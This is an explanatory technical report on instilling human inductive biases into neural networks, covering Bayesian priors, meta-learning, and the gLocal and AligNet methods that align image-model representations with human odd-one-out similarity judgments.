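# Methods for instilling human inductive biases into neural networks

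## What an inductive bias is and how a network can be given one

An inductive bias is anything other than the data that leads a learner to favor one generalization over another. The learner can be a child, an animal or a computer program. This report concerns artificial neural networks, programs that turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs match the examples. How the network then handles an input unlike any of the examples depends partly on its inductive bias.

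People can learn a new word or category from one or a few examples, which researchers call few-shot learning. Networks usually need far more. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a person learns language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while a large language model (a network trained to predict text) needs trillions, and attributes the difference to the models' lack of human-like inductive biases. Researchers have tried to supply those biases in several ways, including training networks on people's judgments of which things are alike, or on thousands of small learning problems generated from a mathematical model of what people expect. They hope these networks will learn from less data and fail less often in unfamiliar conditions. The work also interests cognitive scientists, because a network that acquires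 a human bias through known training shows one way people could have acquired it.

### Why examples do not settle the rule

Suppose an adult points at a red cube and says "dax" to a child who has never heard the word. The example fits the rule that daxes are cubes, the rule that daxes are red, the rule that daxes are red cubes, and any number of stranger rules. Ten more red cubes would eliminate none of these, so whether the child calls a blue cube or a red ball a dax must depend on something besides the data. Griffiths and colleagues give an example that uses strings instead of objects. A learner who hears that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid might propose "3,4 -> 5" as another, assuming that the symbols stand for numbers in order. A different learner might propose "3,4 -> 3", assuming that valid strings reuse the characters of the first.

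Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, conclude from the no-free-lunch theorem that a learner needs some preference among possible functions to generalize at all, and that any such preference helps on some problems and hurts on others. A network therefore has an inductive bias whether or not anyone designed it.

Engineers call this problem underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different networks that do about equally well on held-out data, meaning examples set aside from the same source as the training data. For example, if every cube in a set of training photographs is red and every ball is blue, one network could learn to sort them by shape and another by color. Both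 would score perfectly on the held-out photographs, but they would classify a blue cube differently.

D'Amour and colleagues studied production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. They trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights. They then ran stress tests, which evaluate networks on inputs designed to probe for a particular bias. In every application, they found networks that had matching held-out accuracy but behaved differently under the stress tests.

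D'Amour and colleagues infer from that finding that enforcing a better bias need not lower ordinary accuracy. When underspecification causes a failure, a better-behaved network with the same accuracy exists, but the training procedure can't pick it out. In some other well-known failures, the shortcut does raise accuracy on the original data. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous, and a network that ignored the ink would have done worse on those photographs.

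### Writing a bias down as a prior

Bayesian statistics describes a bias exactly, using a prior, which is a probability distribution over hypotheses before any data arrive. In the dax example, a learner might consider only two hypotheses, the shape rule (daxes are cubes) and the color rule (daxes are red), with prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. To apply Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. This gives the posterior, the learner's distribution after seeing the data.

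Both rules account for the red cube equally well, so the posterior stays at 0.9 and 0.1. To predict whether a new object is a dax, the learner averages the two rules' predictions, weighted by the posterior. This gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 for the blue cube and 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the red ball.

Now the adult points at a red ball and calls that a dax too. If adults never misspeak, this rules out the shape rule. If they get one label in ten wrong, the shape rule scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the color rule scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so after one contrary example the two rules are equally likely, despite the strong initial preference for shape. A second red ball called a dax raises the probability of the color rule to 0.9. The prior matters a great deal when there are few examples, but enough examples can override it unless it gives the color rule a probability of exactly zero.

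*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate over language models and linguistics, argues that the biases of large networks look more like the soft priors of Bayesian models than like a hard limit on which hypotheses a learner can consider. If so, giving a network a human bias changes how much evidence it needs to learn each kind of rule, and enough data can always override the bias.

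### Where a bias can sit

A network's inductive bias comes partly from its architecture, the fixed pattern of its connections. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, which makes it easy for the network to treat a cube in the left corner like a cube in the right. The starting weights also contribute to the bias, because training from different starting weights can produce a different solution. A designer can also change the training data, such as by adding recolored copies of every photograph so that color stops being informative, or change the objective, the quantity that training minimizes, by adding a penalty for unwanted kinds of solutions.

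Goyal and Bengio describe inductive biases as "training data in disguise" because a learner with a good bias needs fewer examples, and more examples can make up for a missing bias. They add that even a good bias may help less on very large datasets, where the harm from a flawed bias is most visible. Few-shot tests are therefore the natural place to look for a benefit.

Work on the shape bias of children shows most clearly how far data alone can create a bias. Children extend a new object name to things of the same shape more readily than to things of the same color or material. In a 2002 experiment, Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds four invented names in weekly play sessions over seven weeks. All the objects that shared a name had the same shape but differed sharply in color and material. By the end, the children also extended new names by shape, while children who had not taken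 part in the sessions did not.

Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, repeated this training with networks. Their smallest network had 60 input units, 20 each for an object's shape, color and texture, and a hidden layer of 30 units between input and output. It learned to name artificial objects by shape. They tested it with an object whose shape, color and texture were all new, and three candidates: one that matched its shape, one its color and one its texture. They counted the candidate whose representation (the list of numbers the hidden layer computes for an input) was most similar to the new object's as the network's choice. Before training, the network chose the shape match 35 percent of the time, about the one in three expected from chance. After training on three examples of each of four categories, it chose the shape match 80 percent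 of the time. A convolutional network trained on images of colored polygons reached 75 percent with six examples of each of eight categories.

The toddlers chose by shape nearly 70 percent of the time after seeing two objects for each of four names, though they also had more than a year of experience outside the play sessions. An earlier network that other researchers trained on roughly 1,000 categories of photographs, with about 1,200 examples each, chose by shape 68 percent of the time on a similar task. The small networks needed much less training data because every name they were trained on followed shape, which isn't true of any child's vocabulary.

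Feinman and Lake also trained the network with names that followed color, and it acquired a color bias. This took even less data than the shape bias. Three examples of each of two categories gave 73 percent. The network can identify a color from one pixel but must combine many to identify a shape. So the data determined which bias the network acquired, and the architecture and the form of the input affected how easily it did so. For example, when Feinman and Lake drew texture into the ordinary color channels, the network favored shape before any training, so they stored texture in a separate image channel.

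### Fine-tuning, distillation and meta-learning

Most attempts to instill human biases use one of a few training techniques. One is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on new data or a new objective. For example, a team might fine-tune a network that recognizes thousands of kinds of objects on people's answers to dax-like questions. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than training from scratch, but it can undo some of what the original training achieved.

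Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs, similarities or biases of another, the teacher. The teacher can be another network or an explicit Bayesian model. Its output can carry more information than a single label. For example, from outputs of 0.9 for the blue cube and 0.1 for the red ball, the student can learn which rule is more plausible and by how much.

Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks so that it learns new tasks of that kind quickly. Each task has a few labeled examples and some test questions, and training rewards good answers to those questions. One form of meta-learning searches for starting weights that can be adapted to a new task in a few training steps. Its best-known algorithm is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). In the other form, in-context meta-learning, the network receives a new task's examples as part of its input and answers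 without changing its weights. Griffiths and colleagues interpret both forms in Bayesian terms. In MAML-like methods, the starting weights act as the prior. In the in-context form, the fixed weights represent a distribution over tasks, and the examples in the input narrow it down.

### Why sampled tasks install a prior

A short calculation shows where the prior comes from in the in-context form. In this example, a network trains on a long series of tasks, each with its own made-up word. For each task, the trainer secretly draws a rule, shape with probability 0.9 or color with probability 0.1. In one task, the network sees a red cube labeled "dax" and then an unlabeled blue cube. It outputs q, its probability that the blue cube is a dax, and the trainer scores it with the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer.

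Nothing in the input reveals which rule the trainer drew. Over many tasks with this same input, the correct answer is "yes" nine times in ten, so the average loss is

L(q) = −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q).

The slope of L is zero where 0.9/q = 0.1/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.9. The average loss is lowest there. With natural logarithms it is 0.325 at q = 0.9, 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.470 at q = 0.99. A network that always answered 0.999 would do about as badly as one that always answered 0.5, because its rare mistakes would each add a large loss. The training data contain only "yes" and "no", so the value 0.9 comes from the proportion of tasks.

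Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, prove the general version. Write D for the labeled examples in a task, x for the question and y for its answer. Many sampled tasks will happen to produce the same D. By Bayes' rule, the share of those tasks that follow a given rule is exactly that rule's posterior probability given D. The correct answers to x across those tasks therefore follow the Bayesian posterior prediction, p(y | x, D). If the network outputs q(y | x, D), its average loss splits into two parts:

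average loss = average of H(p) + average of KL(p‖q).

The first part, the entropy of p, measures the uncertainty left after the examples, which the network cannot change. In the dax case it is 0.325. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q lies from p. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two agree. Minimizing the loss over sampled tasks therefore pushes the network toward the Bayesian prediction for every D and x that the tasks produce, including how that prediction changes with the examples. If the trainer also corrupts one label in ten, the best output for the blue cube is 0.5 after a red cube and a red ball have both been labeled "dax".

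The method is practical because a designer needs only a way to draw tasks from the prior. The designer doesn't have to write the prior into the network or do the Bayesian calculation, which for many priors is too hard to do exactly. Müller and colleagues tested the method on Gaussian processes, a family of priors over smooth curves for which the exact answer can be calculated, and found that the network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. For a more complicated prior with no exact solution, their network came closer to the correct prediction than two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster.

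### What the derivation assumes

The network must be large and flexible enough to represent the Bayesian prediction, and training must find it. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) calls these two conditions realizability and convergence, and notes that theory alone does not guarantee either for a real network. Both have to be tested by experiment. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) set out the Bayesian theory of meta-learning, and *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) then compared trained networks with exact Bayesian solutions on prediction and gambling problems. The networks behaved like the exact solutions, and their computations had a similar structure, in that one system could approximately simulate the other. These problems were small enough to have known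 exact answers, so it is less certain that the findings hold for very large models.

The new tasks must also come from the same distribution as the training tasks. A network trained on shape rules and color rules has no guaranteed behavior when an adult names things by texture. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) studied this limit with coin flips. The researchers trained networks to predict flips of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely. They then tried to adapt the networks to narrower tasks without changing the weights, by searching for the best short prefix to put before the flips. For a single coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time, a suitable prefix gave optimal predictions. When the coin was equally likely to land heads 20 percent or 80 percent of the time, no prefix gave optimal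 predictions. A prefix acts as extra evidence, which concentrates the uniform prior around one bias. Only changing the weights could produce a distribution with two separate peaks.

Input alone can therefore select among the hypotheses that training covered, but a different prior generally requires different training. The mathematics also doesn't guarantee that the prior will be a human one. A network learns a shape bias if nine in ten of its training tasks depend on shape, and would learn a color bias from the same proportion of color tasks, so how closely its prior matches a human one depends on where the tasks come from.

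### Measuring human biases and comparing models with people

Researchers need to measure people's biases to know which ones to give a network and to check whether it has acquired them. The most direct way is to test how people generalize from a few examples. As in the dax question, researchers show people one or two instances, ask about new ones, and record the answers. Researchers can also collect similarity judgments, for example by asking people to rate how alike two pictures are. A network's representations also place inputs nearer to or farther from one another, so researchers can compare these distances with people's judgments. When the two match well, the network has a human-aligned representation, a term that refers only to similarities, not to values or intentions.

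Ratings are hard to compare across people because one person's 7 may be another's 5. The odd-one-out task avoids this problem by showing a person three images and asking which is least like the other two. Given a red cube, a blue cube and a red ball, someone who picks the ball has grouped by shape, and someone who picks the blue cube has grouped by color. To get a network's choice, the researcher finds the two images whose representations are most similar and counts the third as the odd one out. People have made millions of these choices about the object photographs in the THINGS collection.

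People disagree with one another, so a model's score means little without a reference level. The noise ceiling provides one by measuring how well people's answers predict other people's answers. Suppose 90 out of 100 people pick the ball. Two people chosen at random will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a model that always picks the ball will agree with a random person 90 percent of the time. The ceiling therefore depends on whether the researcher compares single answers or averages, and a model that reaches it can still miss the minority view completely.

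By measures of this sort, current models still differ from people. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, gave 50 large language models the same 258 experiments on commonsense reasoning that people had taken, and computed R², the squared correlation between the average human and average model answers. The best models reached 0.59 on experiments in text and 0.43 on those with video. When the researchers used half of the human participants to predict the other half, R² was 0.93 for text and 0.92 for video. Larger and newer models came closer to people, but this improvement was much slower than their gains in mathematics and coding.

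Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8 percent when a model had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The test measures reliability rather than inductive bias, and it exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use because every starting question was one that at least one model had already failed. Still, a person who can count the mugs in one picture can generally count them in the next, and the models were less dependable at applying the same skill again.

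*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) is closer to the dax question. It compared how people and language models extend patterns in an artificial language task. The human participants had no difficulty generalizing from grammatical form alone. The models did consistently worse on passive sentences than on active ones, and when they did generalize, they appear to have relied on similarity of meaning.

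## Reshaping image representations with human odd-one-out choices

People's odd-one-out choices can be used to train neural networks as well as to evaluate them. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) used these choices to rearrange the representations of existing image networks, then tested whether this made it easier to learn categories from a few examples. The result is now of historical interest because the networks date from 2022 or earlier, but later methods reuse the paper's central step.

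Ordinary training leaves much of a representation's layout unspecified. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes has to keep the classes apart, but its objective doesn't require tabby cats to lie nearer to other cats than to raccoons. CLIP networks learn by placing each image near its own caption, but once two groups of images are far apart, moving one of them somewhere else hardly changes the loss. Human odd-one-out choices could supply the missing information about which distant categories belong together.

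### Earlier attempts to fit networks to human judgments

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018) compared five networks with people's ratings of how similar pairs of images were, on a scale from 0 to 10. Similarities between the networks' representations only partly matched the ratings, and transforming the representations improved the match. In *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, Roads and Love (2020) report that other groups trained networks to predict human similarity judgments fairly accurately.

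Roads and Love collected judgments on a larger scale, with 384,277 trials covering 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images. In each trial, a person saw one photograph surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Most random groupings would have been uninformative (for example, a squid with a fire truck and a banana), so they used an algorithm to select the trials likely to reveal the most. Networks that classified images more accurately did not match people's similarity judgments any better.

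In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) compared dozens of networks and found a correlation of only 0.099 between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with human odd-one-out choices. Larger networks did no better than smaller ones, and the training data and objective mattered more. They also fitted a linear transform of the networks' representations to the human choices. This improved agreement with those choices, and the improvement carried over to two other collections of human judgments. They had not yet tested whether the transform makes a network better at anything else.

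### The THINGS choices

The human choices came from the THINGS project, which covers 1,854 concepts for nameable objects. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes the full set. Each concept had a single photograph. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw three photographs at a time and clicked the odd one out. The instructions told them to focus on the object but gave no criterion for oddness.

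The researchers collected about 5.5 million choices and discarded the 15 percent that came from workers who answered too fast or too repetitively, or who gave inconsistent ages. The remaining 4.7 million choices, from 12,340 people, cover less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets.

The noise ceiling was about 68 percent when different people judged the same triplet and 86 percent when the same person judged a triplet again after 16 to 20 others, though some people may have remembered their first answer. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from differences between people rather than carelessness, and no single representation can match everyone.

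The 2023 experiment probably used far fewer than 4.7 million choices. Its paper describes the full set but doesn't give the number used in the fit. The experiment followed the 2022 procedure, which put two thirds of the objects in a training group and one third in a test group, and dropped every triplet that mixed the two. This leaves only about 30 percent of triplets (two thirds cubed) for training and 4 percent (one third cubed) for testing. In 2022, this left about 433,000 training choices and 54,000 test choices from an earlier THINGS release of 1.46 million. A review, *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), names that release as the source for the 2023 experiment too, and the papers on the 2022 and 2023 experiments both report exactly 46.71 percent agreement for the same unmodified network. If the 2023 experiment did use the full set, the same split would give about 1.4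 million training choices.

### Predicting a choice from a representation

To train on these choices, the researchers need a formula that turns a representation into a prediction. The similarity S_ij of images i and j is the dot product of their representations: multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. A softmax then converts the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities:

p(k is the odd one out) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)].

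The more similar i and j are, compared with the other two pairs, the higher the probability the model assigns to a person picking k.

Suppose a network describes each image with only two numbers, the first for how red and round it looks, the second for whether it is food. A tomato is (2, 1), a red ball is (2, 0) and a banana is (0, 1). The similarities are 4 for tomato and ball, 1 for tomato and banana, and 0 for ball and banana. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the predicted probability of choosing the banana is 0.94, against 0.05 for the ball and 0.02 for the tomato. Now suppose the person picks the ball, because the other two are food.

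A linear transform multiplies every representation by the same matrix W. The real method also adds a fixed list of numbers, b, which is zero here. If W halves the first number and doubles the second, the tomato becomes (1, 2), the ball (1, 0) and the banana (0, 2). The similarity between tomato and banana is now 4, compared with 1 for tomato and ball, and the predicted probability of choosing the ball rises to 0.94.

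Training finds W by lowering the human loss, which is the average of −log p over the choices people made. In this example, the loss falls from 3.07 to 0.07. The network's weights stay fixed. A large CLIP network represents each image as 768 numbers, so W has about 590,000 entries. W can mix the numbers as well as stretch or shrink them.

### Why a close fit to people can do damage

A more drastic W could delete the first number and double the second. The tomato and the banana then both become (0, 2), and the ball becomes (0, 0). The probability of choosing the ball rises to 0.96 and the loss falls to 0.04, so this W fits the human choice better. But the tomato and the banana are now the same point, so no classifier that uses this representation could tell them apart.

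The THINGS choices do little to prevent this. Three objects drawn at random rarely belong to the same category, so people's answers mostly reveal broad groupings such as food, animals and vehicles. The choices also cover only one photograph per object, so they contain no information about how two pictures of tomatoes differ.

Muttenthaler and colleagues call their first version the naive transform. It minimizes the human loss plus a penalty on the squared entries of W, which keeps the entries small but does not favor the original layout. In a CLIP network, it reduced the distance between curry and scrambled egg from 0.303 to 0.005. Only 12.2 percent of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs kept the same nearest neighbor after the transform.

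### The combined objective

Their solution, the gLocal transform (for "global" and "local"), minimizes the sum of three terms:

(1 − α) L_human + α L_local + λ‖W − cI‖².

L_human, the human loss described earlier, pulls the broad layout of the image representations toward people's odd-one-out choices. α sets the weight of this loss relative to the second term.

L_local protects each image's neighborhood and needs no human answers. For every ImageNet image i, a softmax converts its original similarities to the other images into probabilities p_ij, which are highest for its closest neighbors. The same calculation after the transform gives q_ij. With m images, the loss is

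L_local = −[1/(m² − m)] Σ p_ij log q_ij,

summed over all pairs of different images. Like the logarithmic loss in the meta-learning example, it is lowest when q equals p, which here means that the transform has left the neighborhoods as they were. The similarities in this term are cosine similarities, which ignore the overall length of each list. Before the softmax, the method divides them by a "temperature", and a lower temperature puts more weight on the very closest neighbors.

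In the last term, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a representation unchanged, c is the average of W's diagonal entries, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. This penalty is zero when W scales the whole space uniformly and positive when W stretches some directions more than others. In the tomato example, the penalty is 1.125 for the milder transform and 2 for the one that deletes appearance. With λ = 0.1, the human loss plus the weighted penalty is 0.18 for the milder transform and 0.24 for the other, so the milder one now has the lower total.

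The researchers tried hundreds of settings and kept those that best predicted held-out human choices, without selecting for few-shot accuracy. For two of the CLIP networks, this gave α = λ = 0.1. The combined transform preserved the nearest neighbor of 76.3 percent of the photographs. A version without L_local preserved 73.7 percent, and its average scores on the later tests were within 0.6 points of the combined version's for all four CLIP networks. Most of the repair seems to come from the simple penalty for departing from the original layout, and the neighborhood loss, L_local, adds little.

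### Agreement with people

The experiment covered four CLIP networks and four older networks trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. These are the results for one CLIP network from OpenAI, known as ViT-L/14:

| Measure | Original | Naive | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with THINGS choices, held-out objects | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Correlation with screen arrangements, first set | 0.355 | 0.638 | 0.637 |
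| Correlation with screen arrangements, second set | 0.363 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| Correlation with 0–10 ratings | 0.260 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| Few-shot accuracy, average | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Anomaly detection, average | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |

Chance agreement on the odd-one-out task is 33 percent. In the two arrangement studies, people placed similar photographs close together on a screen. The transforms were not trained on those studies or on the ratings, so the higher correlations show that the transforms captured something more general than how people answer one kind of question. Protecting the local structure barely reduced agreement.

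Even so, agreement reached only about 60 percent, well short of the ceiling. In the 2022 study, networks trained on 400 million to 6.6 billion images all reached 60 to 61.5 percent after a linear transform, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more images alone would close the gap.

### Few-shot classification and anomaly detection

For the few-shot tests, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the fixed representations, usually with five labeled images per class. The naive transform lowered the OpenAI network's accuracy by 20 points on average, while the combined transform raised it by about two. The largest gain from the combined transform was on Entity-13, which groups ImageNet classes into 13 broad categories and tests on subclasses that were absent from training. Accuracy rose from 65.34 to 71.94 percent on Entity-13, but only from 72.22 to 73.03 percent on CIFAR-100,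 which has 100 narrower classes, and from 62.84 to 63.27 percent on a set of textures.

Anomaly detection is the task of deciding whether a new image belongs to a class, given only normal examples of that class. The anomaly score was the average distance from the new image to its five nearest normal examples. The researchers report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal image, so guessing gives 50 percent. The biggest improvement again came under a distribution shift, where the normal test images came from different subclasses than the normal examples. In that setting, the area under the curve on CIFAR-100 rose from 73.69 to 87.11 percent.

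The naive transform also improved average anomaly detection in two of the three CLIP networks for which the paper reports it, despite the paper's general statement that the transform impairs performance. Anomaly detection may have improved because separating one class from the rest depends mainly on the broad layout, while sorting images into 100 classes needs the details that the naive transform destroys.

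The transform did not improve every result. Two CLIP networks trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, lost 0.5 to 1.1 points in few-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 and on textures. The smaller LAION network also got slightly worse at detecting anomalies in four of the ten tests. When the researchers added Tip-Adapter, a separate method for building few-shot classifiers from CLIP networks, the transform helped the OpenAI network but hurt the smaller LAION network on all six datasets.

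The four networks trained only on ImageNet fared worst. One of them, ResNet-50, improved from 49.27 to 59.18 percent on Entity-13 but lost about three points on CIFAR-100, and anomaly detection got worse in nearly every test of the four. Muttenthaler and colleagues conjecture that the transform works only if a network already represents the concepts people use. This makes sense for a linear method, which can amplify or suppress what a representation contains but can't add a concept, such as food, that it lacks.

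### Whether the human choices were responsible

As a control, the researchers replaced every human choice with one of the two objects that the person had not picked, then fitted the transform again. With these replacements, the CLIP networks did slightly worse than with no transform. The gains therefore depend on what people chose, and extra fitting alone doesn't produce them.

The control doesn't rule out the possibility that a transform fitted to WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings, would have produced similar gains without any human similarity judgments. Entity-13 takes its broad categories from WordNet, and the THINGS choices mostly reveal broad categories too.

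### Cost and later work

At the THINGS rate of 10 cents per 20 choices, all 5.5 million choices cost about $27,600 in pay, and the earlier 1.46 million about $7,300. At the median response time of 2.8 seconds, people spent roughly 4,400 hours on the full set. Fitting the transforms, including the search over settings, took about 400 hours on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The few-shot tests took another 5,600 processor-hours, and anomaly detection took about 20 hours on the A100.

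Applying a finished transform takes one matrix multiplication and one addition per image. The thingsvision software documentation page *Aligning neural network representations with human similarity judgments* now offers ready-made transforms for CLIP and the newer DINO and DINOv2 networks. According to the same page, the method makes ImageNet-trained networks worse at few-shot learning.

*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) warns that the network with the best score on comparisons like these may not be the one that works most like a person. It considers how often a comparison would identify the right model if one of the candidates had produced the answers. This problem matters less for few-shot learning, where a transform can be useful whether or not the network works like a person. AligNet, the most direct successor, uses this kind of transform to build a teacher for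 other networks (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*).

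## Transferring the human concept hierarchy to large vision models

People sort things at several levels at once. A poodle is also a dog and an animal, and cognitive scientists call these levels subordinate, basic and superordinate. Vision networks tend to capture the lower levels better than the top one. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision networks pick the cat because they rely more on background color and texture, as Lampinen and Greff explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (2025).

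A linear transform can't add a distinction that a network's representation lacks. Fine-tuning the network's weights could, but THINGS is a poor training set for this because its millions of choices cover only 1,854 photographs. Lampinen and Greff write that large networks quickly overfit to it, memorizing the photographs instead of learning something general, and forget many of their earlier skills.

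AligNet, which Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, uses a network in place of human participants. A linear transform first adjusts one large network so that its odd-one-out choices roughly match people's. Other networks then learn from this network's choices on ten million new questions.

### Training the teacher

The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a network trained, like CLIP networks, to match images with their captions. It represents each image as 1,152 numbers. Muttenthaler and colleagues kept its weights fixed and fitted a transform to the THINGS choices, as in the 2023 experiment, but with a different target.

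The 2023 method treated every click as the right answer, but a single click doesn't show how divided people would be over a triplet. To estimate this, the researchers used VICE, a Bayesian model that learns from the whole set of choices. VICE describes each object with a list of numbers, each with a mean and a variance instead of one fixed value. They drew 50 versions of these lists, calculated the choice probabilities under each version, and averaged them. The average, p*, estimates how people would split over the three images.

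The transform's own predictions, q, come from the same softmax over three similarities as before. The fit minimizes

average of KL(p*‖q) + λ‖W − cI‖².

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human split and the predicted one, and the second is the 2023 penalty for departing from the original layout.

Suppose VICE estimates that 60 percent of people shown the tomato, the red ball and the banana from the previous section would pick the ball, 30 percent the banana and 10 percent the tomato. The milder transform in that example gave the ball a probability of 0.94. Its loss against a single click on the ball was only 0.07, but its divergence from the estimated split is 0.47, because it gives the ball far too much probability.

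This version has no separate term to protect each image's neighborhood, yet it did as well as the full gLocal transform on later tasks. This supports the earlier impression that the simple penalty provides most of the protection. The teacher's agreement with THINGS choices rose from 44.24 to 61.7 percent, against an estimated noise ceiling of 66.67 percent.

### Ten million synthetic choices

The new questions use the 1.28 million training photographs in ImageNet. As with THINGS, random triplets would provide little information about finer distinctions, because more than 99 percent of them would show three different classes. The researchers therefore first grouped the photographs by applying the k-means algorithm to the teacher's transformed representations. K-means places a set number of center points among the images, assigns each image to its nearest center, moves each center to the average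 of its images, and repeats the last two steps. They chose 500 clusters using the "elbow" rule, which means they stopped adding clusters when more would make the groups only slightly tighter.

Each triplet has two random images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher computes the three pairwise similarities and turns them into probabilities, which become the label. If the first two images are poodles and the third is a truck, the teacher will assign almost all the probability to the truck being the odd one out. It may assign less if the third image is an owl, and the label keeps that difference.

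Students trained on random triplets were consistently and substantially worse at learning from one example. Triplets based on ImageNet's class labels worked as well as those based on clusters, so the main benefit of clustering is that the method can be used on unlabeled images.

Muttenthaler and colleagues justify using synthetic data partly by the expense of human judgments. At the rate THINGS paid, ten million human answers would cost about $50,000, so expense alone doesn't rule them out. But each answer would record only a single choice, without the probabilities that the teacher provides.

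In the supplement, Muttenthaler and colleagues report that most of the few-shot benefit remained when they cut the number of images or triplets by as much as a factor of 100. To test whether the 4.7 million human choices in THINGS might therefore be enough, they fine-tuned two networks directly on them under many settings. Nearly all of the resulting networks learned ImageNet classes from one example less accurately than the unmodified versions did. They also matched the THINGS choices less well than the AligNet versions. The researchers suggest that AligNet's softer labels and clustered triplets may account for the difference.

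### Fine-tuning the students

The main students all use the vision transformer (ViT), a common network design, but their earlier training differed. ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L are classifiers trained on ImageNet, with 22, 87 and 305 million weights. DINOv1 and DINOv2 learned from images without labels, CapPa learned to write captions, and a smaller SigLIP network learned to match images with captions.

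For each triplet, the student computes three similarities from its own representations and converts them into probabilities. Write p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. Training minimizes

average of KL(p‖q) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ is the list of all the student's weights and θ₀ is the same list before fine-tuning. The second term makes it costly to move far from the original weights, so the student keeps most of what it learned earlier unless the triplets give it a reason to change.

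The researchers divide the student's similarities by a temperature of 100 before the softmax. Without this step, raw similarities of 400, 300 and 300 would give the first a probability of almost 1. Division reduces them to 4, 3 and 3, which give probabilities of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, so the student's output can represent uncertainty.

Fine-tuning most improved agreement with human choices in the networks that gained least from the linear transform. Before either change, ViT-B agreed with 34.92 percent of the THINGS choices, barely above chance. A linear transform of its representations raised this to 45.47 percent, and AligNet fine-tuning raised it to 60.45 percent. For the smaller SigLIP network, the corresponding figures were 61.53 and 62.54 percent. A network trained on captions apparently represents most of the relevant concepts already, while an ImageNet classifier has to learn some of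 them. In two studies in which people arranged pictures on a screen, fine-tuning also raised ViT-B's correlations with the human arrangements, from 0.056 to 0.748 and from 0.046 to 0.660.

### The Levels test

Most earlier tests compared objects from very different categories. To test several levels of the hierarchy separately, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected Levels, a new dataset of human choices. They recruited 508 people online and kept data from 473, after excluding those who failed attention checks, responded too slowly or did not finish properly. Each person judged 330 triplets of ImageNet photographs, and five people judged each triplet.

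Coarse triplets showed images from three different categories, such as a fox, a starfish and a truck. Fine triplets showed three images from one category. Class-boundary triplets showed two images from one category and one from another. The researchers sampled evenly from 717 categories so that dogs and birds, which have many ImageNet classes, would not dominate.

This table gives the percentage of triplets on which each network chose the same image as most people, before and after AligNet:

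| Network | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.08 → 67.09 | 51.30 → 58.93 | 92.23 → 93.80 |
| ViT-B | 36.10 → 67.72 | 46.04 → 60.02 | 88.73 → 93.99 |
| ViT-L | 35.45 → 68.60 | 40.75 → 59.51 | 93.67 → 94.24 |
| CapPa | 42.99 → 66.06 | 49.36 → 60.21 | 70.37 → 93.09 |
| DINOv1 | 52.44 → 65.70 | 62.92 → 62.92 | 90.09 → 94.03 |
| DINOv2 | 57.38 → 68.56 | 57.72 → 62.24 | 89.74 → 93.45 |
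| SigLIP (small) | 46.88 → 68.47 | 53.44 → 60.94 | 81.96 → 93.75 |
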